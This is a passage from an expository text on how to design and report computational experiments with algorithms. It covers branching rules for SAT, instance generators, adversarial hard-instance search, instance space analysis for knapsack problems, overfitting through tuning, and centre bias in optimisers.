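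The experimenter also has to guess which factors matter, and Hooker admitted that there is no easy way to do this. Ordinary random instances may not help, because some of the structures that make practical instances hard or easy almost never arise by chance. The ten mutually clashing exams in the Edinburgh timetable are an example. An experimenter who suspects that such groups matter has to plant them, in several sizes, in otherwise similar timetables. The resulting instances may be quite unrealistic, but Hooker did not mind, since their purpose is to isolate an effect.

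In a factorial experiment, a researcher can also treat an algorithm's own settings as factors, running it with many different values to learn what each setting does. This avoids the question of how much tuning is fair, which nobody can answer for a horse race.

### Mistakes in the controls

Gent, Grant and colleagues (1997), in *How Not To Do It*, used their own mistakes to show how experiments can go wrong. They had studied forward checking, a constraint satisfaction method that, after each choice, deletes the values it rules out for other variables. They reported that forward checking did not suffer from exceptionally hard instances when there were many constraints. But they had always combined it with a rule that next picks the variable with the fewest remaining values, while the simpler search they compared it with took the variables in a fixed order. When they later ran forward checking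 with a fixed order too, some of the benefit disappeared, which showed that the ordering rule had contributed to it.

Their generators also failed to produce the instances they wanted. One was supposed to forbid three of the nine pairs of values in each constraint. The program calculated 9 × (3/9) as 2.999…, dropped the fraction and forbade two. Every result file recorded the density as 0.222 instead of 0.333, but the researchers noticed the error only when their results disagreed with published ones, a few days before a conference deadline.

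Another fault affected a version of the n-queens puzzle, in which the solver places queens on a board so that none attacks another. The generator restarted its source of random numbers before adding each constraint, and on a board of size 16 it used only the last four binary digits of each number. Those digits were not random enough, so some conflicts appeared more often than others.

### The Hooker–Vinay experiment

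Hooker's own example of a controlled experiment varied the branching rule, which a Davis–Putnam solver uses to choose its next variable. Hooker and Vinay (1995), in *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, asked why some rules work better than others. They put nine rules into the same plain solver and ran each on 152 formulas, sorted into 11 classes. They left out the devices that made competing solvers faster, so that only the branching rule could account for differences between runs.

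One of the best rules at the time came from Jeroslow and Wang. It scores each letter L by adding up, over all clauses that contain L,

J(L) = Σ 2^(−k),

where k is the number of letters in the clause. The solver picks the letter with the highest score and first tries making it true. Suppose A is in two two-letter clauses and one three-letter clause, while its negation a is in one three-letter clause. Then J(A) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.625 and J(a) = 0.125. If B and b are each in two two-letter clauses, both score 0.5, and the solver picks A.

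Jeroslow and Wang justified the rule by arguing that this choice leaves a formula with a good chance of having a solution. Hooker and Vinay called this the satisfaction hypothesis and derived predictions from it.

If the hypothesis is right, a more accurate estimate of that chance should give a better rule. J(A) counts only the clauses that become true when A is true. But making A true also removes its negation, a, from other clauses, which are then harder to satisfy. The score J(A) − J(a), which accounts for both effects, did worse than the original rule in nine of the 11 classes, significantly so in six, and was never significantly better.

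Another prediction is that a solver should do badly if it picks the same variable but tries the opposite value first, since that value satisfies fewer clauses. This reversed rule did about as well as the original in eight classes and better than random choice in nine.

These are the averages for one class, 48 random formulas with 100 variables:

| Branching rule | Seconds | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|
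| Random choice | 23.4 | 9,190 |
| Jeroslow–Wang, J(A) | 0.76 | 180 |
| Jeroslow–Wang, opposite value first | 0.87 | 200 |
| J(A) − J(a) | 11.6 | 4,620 |
| Estimate that also allows for overlapping clauses | 222 | 460 |
| Two-sided, J(A) + J(a) | 0.39 | 80 |

Hooker and Vinay then proposed the simplification hypothesis, that a good rule works by making the remaining formula as simple as possible. In a search with n variables, the solver can skip one of the two values at no more than n − 1 nodes. Most searches visit far more nodes than that, so at nearly all of them the solver has to explore both values and finds no solution under either. The order in which it tries the values then hardly matters, and reaching the contradictions quickly is more important.

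A formula gets simpler fastest when clauses shrink to a single literal, because a one-literal clause fixes the value of its variable. To estimate how often this happens, they modelled the solver's later steps as random. Each step that affects a clause either satisfies it or removes a literal, with equal probability. A clause with k literals shrinks to one only if it loses k − 1 of them before it is satisfied, which has probability 2^(−(k−1)). Jeroslow and Wang's rule used the same powers of two, apart from a factor of two, so it worked well for a reason they had not intended.

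Under the simplification hypothesis, it is better to branch on a variable for which both values lead to a simpler formula, because the solver will probably have to explore both. The two-sided rule therefore adds the scores of a variable's two letters. In the example, B totals 1 and A totals 0.75, so the rule picks B. The two-sided rule was faster than the original Jeroslow–Wang rule in 10 of the 11 classes, and significantly faster in five.

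The study found evidence against Jeroslow and Wang's explanation, which no ranking of programs could have refuted. Judged as a race, it achieved nothing, since other programs were faster than its best rule. The evidence against the satisfaction hypothesis is strong because its predictions failed in several different ways. The evidence for the simplification hypothesis is weaker because Hooker and Vinay proposed it to explain those failures and tested both hypotheses on the same formulas.

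Hooker and Vinay controlled the algorithm better than the instances. Their formulas came from the DIMACS library, the kind of benchmark collection Hooker considered unsuitable for isolating the effects of instance features. They excluded formulas that no rule could solve in two hours, and acknowledged that the library might be a biased sample. Their results clearly depended on the class of formula. In a statistical model of running times, 32 of the 80 interactions between rule and class were significant at the 95% level, where chance alone would produce about four. For example, a rule that branches on the letters of a short clause took half as long as Jeroslow–Wang on one class of graph-colouring formulas, but nearly five times as long on the random formulas in the table. The classes differ in size, origin and structure, so the experiment could not show which of these caused the reversal.

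### Counting nodes or seconds

Hooker wanted experimenters to measure only what their explanation predicts. Both hypotheses about branching rules concern the size of the search tree, so he would count its nodes. Inefficient code does not change the count, so a researcher can write a rough program in a high-level language and use the time she saves to run more experiments. Hooker compared her to an astronomer who simulates a galaxy's evolution and does not care that the simulation takes a different amount of time from the evolution itself.

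Johnson wanted authors to report overall running times even when their papers were mainly about something else. He had seen studies that compared ways of pruning an exhaustive search by counting only the subproblems each one explored. A method that explores fewer subproblems may still be slower overall if it spends far longer on each.

In Hooker and Vinay's own data, choosing a rule by node count alone could mean choosing a much slower one. On 11 formulas from a machine-learning problem, the rule that allows for overlapping clauses needed about 20 nodes on average, while Jeroslow–Wang needed 1,600. But it took 958 seconds, about 60 times as long as Jeroslow–Wang, which took 16.

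Gent and colleagues tested a rule for choosing variables that used an elaborate method to break ties. They measured work by counting consistency checks, the basic operation of their solver. Breaking ties alone took three to five times as many checks as an entire search with a simpler rule, so the elaborate rule looked hopeless. But when they reran the experiments and measured running time, the elaborate rule was faster in many cases, especially on the hardest instances, because the tie-breaking checks ran in very simple code and each took less time than a check in the main search.

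Hooker had anticipated the objection that work per node can vary, and replied that an experimenter should then model that work and count what the model predicts, such as the number of clauses and letters the solver deletes. This is good advice for someone who has such a model, but Gent and colleagues did not know that some of their checks took longer than others until they timed them. Timing also captures work that nobody has thought to count.

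Hooker was right, then, to prefer node counts for testing an explanation. The rule for overlapping clauses takes a long time to calculate, but that would have been an unfair reason to reject the satisfaction hypothesis, and Hooker and Vinay compared the rule's node counts instead. Johnson was right to insist on seconds when the aim is to advise people which rule to use. A researcher can record both measures in the same run with almost no extra work, as Hooker and Vinay did.

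Their disagreement about slow code is harder to settle. Some researchers compare two algorithms with the speed-up techniques removed from both and assume the winner would still win once they were restored. Johnson called this highly suspect, because a technique may help one algorithm much more than the other. He made an exception for studies of solution quality in which the missing techniques would affect only running time, and admitted to having relied on this exception himself.

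Slow runs can make even node counts hard to compare. The rule for overlapping clauses hit the two-hour limit so often that Hooker and Vinay could compare its counts fairly in only five of the 11 classes. The rule itself was slow here, but a badly written program would have had the same effect.

Fast code also matters when the interesting cases are rare. Gent and colleagues looked for exceptionally hard formulas in random 3-SAT and found none with 1,000 formulas at each setting, or with 10,000. They found some with 100,000, in an experiment that ran for a month and would have taken most of a year with code ten times slower. They concluded that code has to be fast enough for the experiment but need not be the fastest available, a position close to Johnson's.

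### Generated instances checked against real ones

Even a well-controlled experiment may study a feature that hardly varies in practice. Real instances avoid this problem, but an experimenter can seldom find two that differ in only one respect. Angriman, van der Grinten and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis*, suggest testing whether an algorithm called KADABRA runs faster on networks with a small diameter. The diameter is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two points that are farthest apart, and KADABRA estimates how often each point lies on the shortest routes between others. They recommend selecting public networks with both large and small diameters. But a road network typically has a large diameter and a social network a small one, and the two also differ in how many links each point has, so if KADABRA is slower on the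 road network, the diameter may not be the reason.

Johnson therefore recommended checking results on structured random instances against real ones. He particularly liked generators with adjustable structure, which let a researcher study the effect of structure as well as size. One example was Richard Anderson's program for producing networks.

If clustering hurts heuristic A on generated cities, for example, A should also do badly on the clustered instances in TSPLIB. If it does, a researcher has some reason to trust results from generated instances at sizes that TSPLIB lacks. If it doesn't, some other feature of the real instances must matter, and she can try adding it to the generator.

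### Simulated annealing on two kinds of graph

Johnson had already seen how much the type of instance could matter when he helped test simulated annealing, a method that physicists had introduced in the early 1980s. An ordinary local search can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If the change raises the cost by Δ, the program accepts it with probability

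e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature, which the program gradually lowers. With Δ = 2, the probability is about 37% at T = 2 and 2% at T = 0.5.

In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1989), Johnson, Aragon and colleagues tested simulated annealing on graph partitioning, which means dividing the points of a network into two equal groups with as few links as possible between them. The best-known heuristic for this problem was the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, from 1970. Running times differed by factors of up to 1,000, so comparing one run of each algorithm would have been unfair. In the time a slow algorithm needs for one run, a user could run a fast one many times and keep the best result.

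The experiments used two types of generated network, random networks and geometric networks, which link points that lie close together. On sparse random networks, annealing tended to beat Kernighan–Lin as the number of points grew, even after allowing for annealing's much longer running time. On the geometric networks, Kernighan–Lin won by a substantial margin. Someone who had tested only large, sparse random networks would have concluded that annealing was the better method, and someone who had tested only geometric ones would have concluded the opposite. The invented heuristics A and B differ in the same way.

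Johnson and colleagues were more cautious about simulated annealing's defeat than about its victory. The programmer must choose many of its settings, including the starting temperature and the speed of cooling. Experiments can show that it works well with some settings, but its defenders can always blame a poor result on bad settings. The best Johnson and colleagues could do was try so many that a much better one seemed unlikely. This was a sensible precaution, since several early papers, mentioned in Johnson's later guide, had dismissed annealing after using settings that severely limited its running time.

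They also separated the general annealing program from the problem-specific parts, so they could keep the first and replace the second. In part two of *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Johnson, Schevon and colleagues (1991) tested annealing on graph colouring and number partitioning. Graph colouring means giving linked points different colours while using few colours overall. Given a lot of computing time, annealing could beat the traditional methods on certain types of graph. Number partitioning means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible. On this problem, annealing lost to an algorithm by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp on all but relatively small instances. Once the experimenters accounted for running time, it could not even beat repeated runs of the simple local search on which it was based.

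### Generators modelled on applications

Unstructured random distances had made some programs for the asymmetric TSP look much better than they were. In *The Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem*, Cirasella, Johnson and colleagues (2001) replaced this single kind of test with many, writing new generators modelled on applications such as collecting coins from pay phones in a city with one-way streets or ordering the reads from a computer disk. A disk spins in only one direction, so going from one piece of data to another can take longer than going back. DIMACS still distributes the programs for all 12 types of random instance, along with the real instances from TSPLIB and elsewhere that the study used.

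The experiments compared three families of heuristics for the traveling salesman problem. The first builds a tour from scratch, for instance by always going to the nearest unvisited city. The second starts with a complete tour and rearranges segments of it. The third assigns each city a successor so that the total distance is as short as possible, then joins the resulting loops into a single tour.

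No algorithm was best on every class of instance, but the best tours in each class came from either a loop-joining algorithm by Weixiong Zhang or a repeated version of a segment-rearranging method by Paris Kanellakis and Christos Papadimitriou. Loop joining should do especially well where the shortest assignment has few loops, as it does with independent random distances, so a testbed of only such distances would favour it. Cirasella and colleagues, who included Zhang, called their report preliminary and their conclusions tentative. Still, a user choosing a heuristic for a new application can start by trying these two.

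The generators also let later researchers make new instances of the same types. A 2011 paper by Srour and van de Velde used 267 instances in its main dataset and 158 in a separate one for verification, and both datasets included some from these generators. The instances are listed on a repository page called *cirasella instances*.

### Flow-shop scheduling

In a permutation flow shop, every job goes through the same machines in the same order, and every machine processes the jobs in the same sequence. The scheduler chooses that sequence, usually to finish the last job as early as possible. Suppose job X needs one hour on the first machine and five on the second, while job Y needs five and one. Running X first finishes both jobs in seven hours, while running Y first takes 11 because the second machine is idle for the first five.

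Researchers usually tested algorithms for flow-shop scheduling on a standard set of instances in which every processing time came from the same uniform distribution. In a factory, processing times are more likely to follow a pattern. A large job may take a long time on every machine, or one machine may be slow with every job. Watson, Barbulescu and colleagues (1999), in *Algorithm Performance and Problem Structure for Flow-Shop Scheduling*, built a generator that could introduce such patterns. As the instances became more realistic, a leading algorithm performed worse, and simpler, faster methods outperformed it.

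On structured instances they found plateaus, large sets of neighbouring schedules that all finish at the same time, and they suspected that these partly explained the change in ranking. A local search on a plateau gets no indication of which way to go, so an algorithm that carefully examines every neighbouring schedule may waste much of its effort. This explanation is more tentative than the change in ranking itself, since they showed that the plateaus exist but only hypothesised their effect.

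The same group went further in *Contrasting Structured and Random Permutation Flow-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2002), using instances modelled on features of some real manufacturing environments. Most of the algorithms easily solved most of these structured instances to optimality, unlike the hard random ones. The choice of algorithm may therefore matter much less for a factory with such instances than the races on random instances suggested. Random processing times had made flow-shop scheduling look too hard, the opposite of the effect random distances had on the asymmetric TSP.

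## Searching for instances that defeat a solver

In adversarial instance generation, a search program repeatedly alters instances to make one particular solver take as long as possible. The researcher doesn't have to guess which features of an instance matter, as she does in a controlled experiment. Researchers have generated slow-to-solve SAT and TSP instances this way since at least 2006. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) turned the idea into a routine that needs only a solver, a way of writing instances as lists of numbers, and computing time. The routine is intended for new problems, which have no instance library and which researchers usually test on random instances.

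### How the search works

The researcher first draws random instances of various sizes and picks a size at which the solver takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Smaller instances are hard to time accurately, and tens of thousands of trials on larger ones would take too long.

She then needs an encoding, which represents every instance of that size as a list of numbers. A symmetric TSP instance with 20 cities has 20 × 19/2 = 190 distances, so any list of 190 whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 describes one. An optimiser proposes a list, the solver solves that instance, and the optimiser receives only the running time. It uses the times so far to choose the next list. A simple optimiser changes a few numbers in the slowest list it has found and keeps the change if the solver takes longer. Others maintain a population of lists and combine the slow ones.

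Fravel and colleagues tried up to 256 ready-made optimisers and recommend a fixed set of 20. Each gets two runs of 15,000 trials, and the two or three most successful kinds then get five runs of 100,000.

The searches ran on a shared university cluster, where an instance could look slow just because other jobs were using the same machine. Fravel and colleagues therefore used the cluster's times only to guide the search, and timed the slowest instances again on a single reference machine. They called the slowest ones champions.

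### Results on four problems

They tested the routine on SAT, the TSP, the Hamiltonian cycle problem and a form of flow-shop scheduling in which each machine may process the jobs in its own order. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network has a round trip that follows existing links and visits every point exactly once. For comparison, they drew at least as many random instances from the same encodings as one run of the search had tried, and kept the slowest to solve.

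Some solvers make random choices that depend on a seed. The table therefore gives median times for seeds 1–7 and, separately, for seeds 8–30, which the searches never used.

| Problem and size | Solver | Champion, seeds 1–7 | Champion, seeds 8–30 | Slowest random draw, seeds 1–7 | Slowest random draw, seeds 8–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | Fastest of three | 12.0 s (no seeds) | – | 0.47 s (no seeds) | – |
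| TSP, 20 cities | Concorde | 13.5 s | 8.0 s | 0.70 s | 0.79 s |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | Concorde | 1.12 s | 0.48 s | 0.35 s | 0.28 s |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 238.6 s | 235.3 s | 4.5 s | – |

The hardest flow-shop instance the search found took the solver 53 times as long as the slowest of 100,000 random instances, and about 1,800 times as long as a typical random instance, which took 0.13 seconds. The slowest instance of the same size in a standard library took 3.8 seconds. The hardest TSP instance the search found took more than three times as long as the slowest of 58 TSPLIB instances, which has 229 cities.

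For SAT, each formula's score was the time of the fastest of three solvers, so a formula counted as hard only if all three were slow. The random formula that took 0.47 seconds came from a version of the encoding in which the number of clauses could vary. Among random formulas with 1,000 clauses, the same number as in the hardest formula the search found, the slowest took only 0.07 seconds. When the number of clauses could vary, the search converged on 4.4 per variable, close to the threshold, although no information about the threshold was built into it.

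For Hamiltonian cycles, the search improved on random draws only about threefold on the seeds it had used and less than twofold on new ones. Fravel and colleagues could not tell whether the small size, the encoding or the number of trials explained the small improvement. The comparison also slightly favours the search, because a champion is the best of several runs, while the random control had only as many draws as one run. More random draws would probably not close a 26-fold or 53-fold gap, but they might narrow this one.

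Finding a slow instance doesn't explain why it is slow. On the TSP champion, a simple local search came within 1% of the optimum from 262 of 300 starting points, so good tours are easy to find and Concorde probably spends most of its time proving that no tour is shorter. The distances are all similar, which may make many tours nearly the same length. But in another experiment, with distances up to 10,000, the search for hard instances found an even slower one with much more varied distances, on which local search came that close from only 86 of 300 starting points. Researchers would need controlled experiments to find out why either instance is slow.

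### Other solvers and other seeds

An instance can be hard only for particular solvers, because for any instance there is an algorithm that stores the answer and prints it. A fourth SAT solver, march, which had played no part in the search, solved the SAT champion in 0.63 seconds. Fravel and colleagues then ran a new search against four solvers, including march. The hardest formula it found took the fastest of them 1.36 seconds, still more than 130 times as long as a typical draw.

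Flow-shop instances varied in the same way. A six-job instance bred against the solver CP-SAT took it 18.2 seconds to solve, but took CP Optimizer 0.33 seconds. But the ten-job champion, bred against CP Optimizer, was also hard for CP-SAT, which could not prove a schedule optimal within ten minutes.

A search can also overfit to the solver's random seeds, by finding instances that are slow only for the seeds it used. One of the TSP champions took 9.97 seconds on the seeds used in the search and 1.31 on the others. Suppose that every one of 100,000 instances takes 1 second on nine seeds in ten and 10 seconds on the tenth. If a researcher scores each instance by its median over seven seeds, the score is 10 seconds when at least four of the seven are slow. The probability of this is

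35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027.

About 270 of the instances would therefore look ten times as slow as they usually are, and a search that keeps the slowest would pick one of them. On 23 new seeds, that instance's median would almost certainly fall back to 1 second. One of the Hamiltonian cycle champions lost its whole advantage this way, taking 0.61 seconds on the original seeds but 0.27 on new ones, slightly less than the slowest random draw.

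Experts can still build harder instances. Fravel and colleagues ran the three SAT solvers on all 498 formulas in the competition archive with at most 200 variables and 1,000 clauses. The weaker of their two main champions was harder than 387 (78%) of them. The formulas that were at least as hard all came from seven families built around a hidden contradiction, for example in a counting or parity argument. Hard-TSPLIB is a collection of 40 TSP instances designed to be slow for Concorde, and 23 of them took more than a minute.

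The search is also limited to small instances, because trials take longer as it finds harder ones. Running 100,000 trials takes about four hours at 0.15 seconds each, but nearly 12 days at 10 seconds each.

### Programs that write hard instances

A list of 190 distances does not show how to build a similar instance with 1,000 cities. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for short programs that generate instances. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a scoring function favors instances on which a heuristic's answer is far from the optimum, rather than those on which the heuristic takes a long time.

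One of their targets was Best Fit, the bin-packing heuristic from Johnson's thesis, with the items arriving in random order. In the worst case previously known, it used on average 1.3 times as many bins as the optimum. An ordinary search over lists of 13 item sizes raised this ratio to 1.478, but the list it found was irregular and suggested no pattern. The language model's best program reached 1.497 with items of only four sizes, and the researchers simplified that program by hand.

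The simplified instance has six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. The optimum is two bins, one for each size. Best Fit usually mixes the sizes in the first bin, and no mixture of sixths and sevenths adds up to exactly 1. This wastes space, so the remaining items don't fit in one bin, and Best Fit needs three bins in more than 99% of orders. The same construction works with numbers larger than six and seven, and the ratio approaches 1.5.

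Tests on long random lists, like Johnson's later ones, would not have revealed this weakness. The extra 50% is only one bin, though, so a company that packs thousands of bins should not expect to need 50% more.

### Mapping the instances

Adversarial search finds a few extreme instances. With instance space analysis, researchers can see how a whole testbed is spread out and where each algorithm does well. Smith-Miles and Muñoz, in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe the procedure. The researcher runs several algorithms on a varied set of instances and measures numerical features of each instance. Software selects the features f₁ to f_k that best predict performance and combines them into two coordinates,

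z₁ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k

z₂ = b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b_k f_k.

Each instance becomes a point on a plane, with its position set by weighted combinations of its features. The weights are chosen so that running times and features change as steadily as possible across the plane. A machine-learning method then marks out each algorithm's footprint, the region where it should perform well. Empty regions show which kinds of instance the testbed lacks, and the researcher can generate instances to fill them and draw the map again.

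Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz (2021), in *Revisiting where are the hard knapsack problems? via Instance Space Analysis*, applied this to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most profitable set of items within a weight limit. They generated 200 instances of each of 20 kinds, with 1,000 items per instance, measured 44 features and ran three exact solvers. One feature was the proportion of pairs of items in which one is at least as profitable as the other and no heavier.

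The instances that were hard for the two best solvers, Combo and Minknap, formed two clusters. In one, an item's profit was closely related to its weight. In the other, many items had the same profit per unit of weight. Instances in both clusters had few items that were obviously better than others, so a solver could rule out little in advance.

Combo's footprint covered nearly the whole map, and Minknap was the better choice only in a small area of easy instances. Combo would also have won on a simple average, so here the map was useful mainly for explaining where Minknap fails. On one kind of instance, Minknap took 651 milliseconds on average and Combo took 0.07.

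Smith-Miles and colleagues then chose 26 target points in the gaps and at the edges of the map, and evolved 1,300 new instances towards them. The new instances were more varied, as intended, but Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker found in *A New Class of Hard Problem Instances for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem* that they were no harder. Combo solved them in 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 36 for the original 4,000.

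Jooken and colleagues used theory to build harder instances. They gave the items weights of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the knapsack's capacity, with profits almost equal to the weights, and added some small items. They proved that, with suitable settings, any knapsack with no room for another item is worth nearly as much as the best one. A solver therefore cannot discard many candidates by comparing bounds. Combo failed to solve 263 of their 3,240 instances within two hours, but it solved the slowest instance from an older collection in about two minutes.

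Some of the new instances lay outside the area of the map that the earlier ones occupied, so filling the known gaps had not covered every kind of hard instance. This is partly because Smith-Miles and colleagues had limited weights to 1,000, and they warned against applying their conclusions to much larger numbers. All 263 unsolved instances had a capacity of 10 billion. With a capacity of one million, Combo solved instances of the new kind in 0.43 seconds on average.

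A map also depends on its features. In *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022), Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker used the original 44 features to predict the logarithm of Combo's running time on difficult older instances. These features explained 42% of the variation, and adding 14 new ones raised this to 69%. Two instances that are close together on the first map may therefore differ in something important. Computing the new features for 1,422 instances took about 249 hours of processor time, while Combo solved the same instances in 11 minutes. The computation may be worthwhile for understanding what makes an instance hard, but it takes too long to be useful for choosing a solver.

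### Should every paper report its hardest instances?

Fravel and colleagues propose that every experimental paper report the hardest instances that a search with a fixed budget finds for its own solver, alongside its benchmark results. Many research groups have enough computing time to do this. The recommended routine takes about 600,000 trials to compare the 20 optimisers and another million for the two best kinds. At one second per trial, that is about 440 hours of processor time, which many processors can share. Fravel and colleagues estimate a few hundred to a few thousand hours per problem. Their own study used 184,000 hours, mostly to validate the method.

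The proposal makes most sense for a new problem with no library. A paper that reported only typical random draws for the ten-job flow shop would give a running time of 0.13 seconds, and readers would not learn that some instances of the same size take four minutes. The proposal also suits experimental analysis papers, where the aim is to find an algorithm's weaknesses. But applying it to every experimental paper goes too far. In an application paper, the factory's own circuit boards matter more than a contrived set of distances, and an experimental average-case paper is about one stated distribution.

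Such a search is also more informative when it finds a slow instance than when it finds none. An instance that takes four minutes shows that the solver has a weakness, but a search that finds nothing slow may mean that the solver is robust, that the encoding was too narrow, or that the search was too short. Authors have little incentive to look hard for their own solver's failures. Fixing the set of optimisers and the search budget reduces this problem, but authors still choose the encoding, so they should publish it and let rivals run their own searches.

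Readers cannot rank two solvers by their worst reported times, since each time comes from a different search. It would be fairer to run both solvers on the hardest instances found for each, as Fravel and colleagues did with some of their flow-shop instances.

Even a fair comparison of this kind is weak evidence of how solvers perform in ordinary use. At the sizes tested, no formula from applications in the SAT archive was nearly as hard as the champions, so a solver that is slow on a champion may still be the best choice for a company's timetables.

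Hard instances can also help researchers improve an algorithm. In an experiment in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), a language model wrote heuristics using feedback on inputs that had defeated an earlier heuristic. These had smaller worst-case losses than the heuristics it wrote using feedback on random inputs. Good results on instances used this way are no longer independent evidence, so the researcher has to run the search again on the improved algorithm.

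## Testing tuned, learned and AI-written algorithms on new instances

Instances also stop being a fair test of an algorithm once researchers have tuned it on them, that is, chosen its parameters or design according to its results on them. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings of a TSP heuristic on the same 25 instances and keeps the best one. That setting may really be better than the rest, but it may also have done best by chance, or because it exploits a feature that those 25 instances share and other people's instances lack.

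### Luck and shared features

Luck alone can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose all 100 settings are equally good, and each one's results, measured as percentages above a lower bound, have a standard deviation of 5 points across instances. An average over 25 instances then has a standard error of 5/√25 = 1 point. If the 100 averages are independent and normally distributed, the best of them will typically be about 2.5 points better than the true mean, and the researcher would report that difference as an improvement even though the settings are equally good.

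Running every setting on the same instances reduces the gain from luck, just as it reduces the noise in a comparison of two heuristics. If the settings' results have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.95 it is still 0.56 points, which matters when a fast version of Lin–Kernighan finds tours only 1.5% above the optimum.

Using 2,500 instances instead of 25 would cut the gain from luck to a tenth, but it would not reduce the gain from exploiting a feature that all the instances share. If a generator never produces an item smaller than 20, a bin-packing heuristic that relies on this will do as well on 2,500 of the generator's instances as on 25.

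The distinction matters more when a computer does the tuning. The best of a million equally good settings is typically only 4.9 standard errors better than the mean, so the gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. But a search through a million programs has far more chances to find one that exploits a peculiarity of the generator, and it will keep that program because it scores well.

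### Johnson's rule and Hooker's question

Johnson mainly wanted authors to account for tuning honestly. If they used the same settings for every instance and reported them, he saw no reproducibility problem. If the settings differed between instances, he required the paper to describe an algorithm for adjusting them and to include the time it takes in all reported running times. If a heuristic tries 20 settings for a minute each and then runs for ten minutes with the best, its running time is 30 minutes.

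A researcher who follows this rule can still overfit. She can choose one setting for the whole testbed after hundreds of trials, report it correctly, and publish results that don't hold on other instances. Johnson's remedy for tuning in races, a large and varied testbed, also gives some protection here. Luck affects the results less when the testbed is large, and the instances are less likely to all share a feature when it is varied.

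Hooker asked whether a researcher who tunes her own program to the benchmark before a race should also tune her competitor's, and how much work on it would match the work on her own. Asking every developer for a plain version with general-purpose settings would not settle what is fair, because the developer of a new program still has to choose those settings and has no reason to choose ones that do badly on the accepted benchmark.

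Automatic tuning can make a comparison fairer, because a researcher can give every algorithm the same tuning program, training instances and number of trials. This also satisfies Johnson's rule if she counts the tuning time. The comparison is still not perfectly even, since an algorithm with 20 parameters needs more trials than one with two.

### Held-out instances

The usual protection against overfitting is to set some instances aside before the work begins, tune on the others, and run the finished algorithm on the held-out instances once. In the example with 100 equally good settings, the apparent gain of 2.5 points would disappear. If the researcher resumes tuning after seeing the result, the held-out instances become tuning instances and she needs new ones.

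Testing an algorithm on held-out instances from the generator used for tuning cannot show whether the algorithm depends on that generator. For example, in the asymmetric TSP with independent random distances, a solver that relies on the assignment bound does equally well on tuning and held-out instances. Its weakness appears only on instances from another source, such as TSPLIB.

*Benchmarking in Optimization* therefore recommends that researchers limit claims about an algorithm or its settings to the instances they tested, and be cautious about extending them. A test on held-out instances justifies a somewhat broader claim, about the whole generator or library they came from. To support claims beyond that, researchers have to test on instances from another source, as several have now done with well-known algorithms.

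### Optima at the centre of the search range

Many heuristics look for the lowest value of a function f(x), where x is a list of d numbers within some range. A standard test is the sphere function,

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²,

with each number between −100 and 100. Its lowest point is at zero, exactly in the middle of the range, as it is for many other functions in a popular test set.

A program can find that point without evaluating the function. Suppose it starts at x = 4 and keeps halving x. After 30 steps it is at about 0.000000004, almost exactly the minimum of x². If someone moves the minimum to 1, the program still heads for 0 and ends about 1 away from the minimum.

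Real heuristics can have the same fault in a less obvious form. Many of them create a new candidate by combining old ones:

x_new = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c(x_a − x_b).

If the function and all the old candidates move by a distance s, the shift cancels out in the difference, so the new candidate moves by (w₁ + w₂ + …)s. The search behaves the same way everywhere only if the weights add up to 1. The halving rule fails this condition because its only weight is 1/2.

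Kůdela wrote about this fault, known as centre bias, in 2022. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), he tested 90 methods for it. He ran each method 20 times on 13 functions of 30 variables, with up to 50,000 function evaluations per run. Then he shifted every function by 10% of its range and ran the methods again. An unbiased method should do about as well on the shifted function as on the original, so the ratio of its average error after the shift to its average error before should be close to 1.

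He took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios and called a method biased if that mean exceeded 10. The geometric mean limits the effect of a single odd result. One method had a ratio of about 49,500 on one function, but this raised its mean only by a factor of 2.3, to 3.95, which is below the threshold.

By this standard 47 of the 90 methods were biased. The earliest of them dated from 2012, and the fault had become very common among methods published in the last few years before the study. These are some of the results:

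| Method | Year | Geometric mean of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Particle Swarm Optimization | 1995 | 0.97 |
| Differential Evolution | 1997 | 0.97 |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Harris Hawks Optimization | 2019 | 162,000 |
| Runge Kutta Optimizer | 2021 | 73,600 |

Kůdela's title overstates what this test shows. The ratio measures how much a method gains from a centred optimum, and a biased method may still do fairly well without that gain. On the Rastrigin function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer had practically no error before the shift and an error of 29.9 after it. Differential Evolution had an error of 398 both times, so the Runge Kutta Optimizer, though biased, was still better on the shifted function. But LSHADE, an unbiased method, had an error of 11. Testing only on the centred function would have put the Runge Kutta Optimizer ahead of LSHADE, which is the wrong order when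 the optimum is elsewhere.

An algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on the test instances. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) compared optimisers for building design. Harris Hawks Optimization came first on centred functions of 30 variables but last on shifted and rotated versions of the same functions. It finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

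Shifting the optimum is an old remedy for this bias and takes no extra effort. According to *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020), several benchmarks published since 2005 do so for this reason. Most of the biased methods appeared years after those benchmarks, so the existence of a better test was not enough, because researchers could still choose the old one.

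### Centre bias in AI-written optimisers

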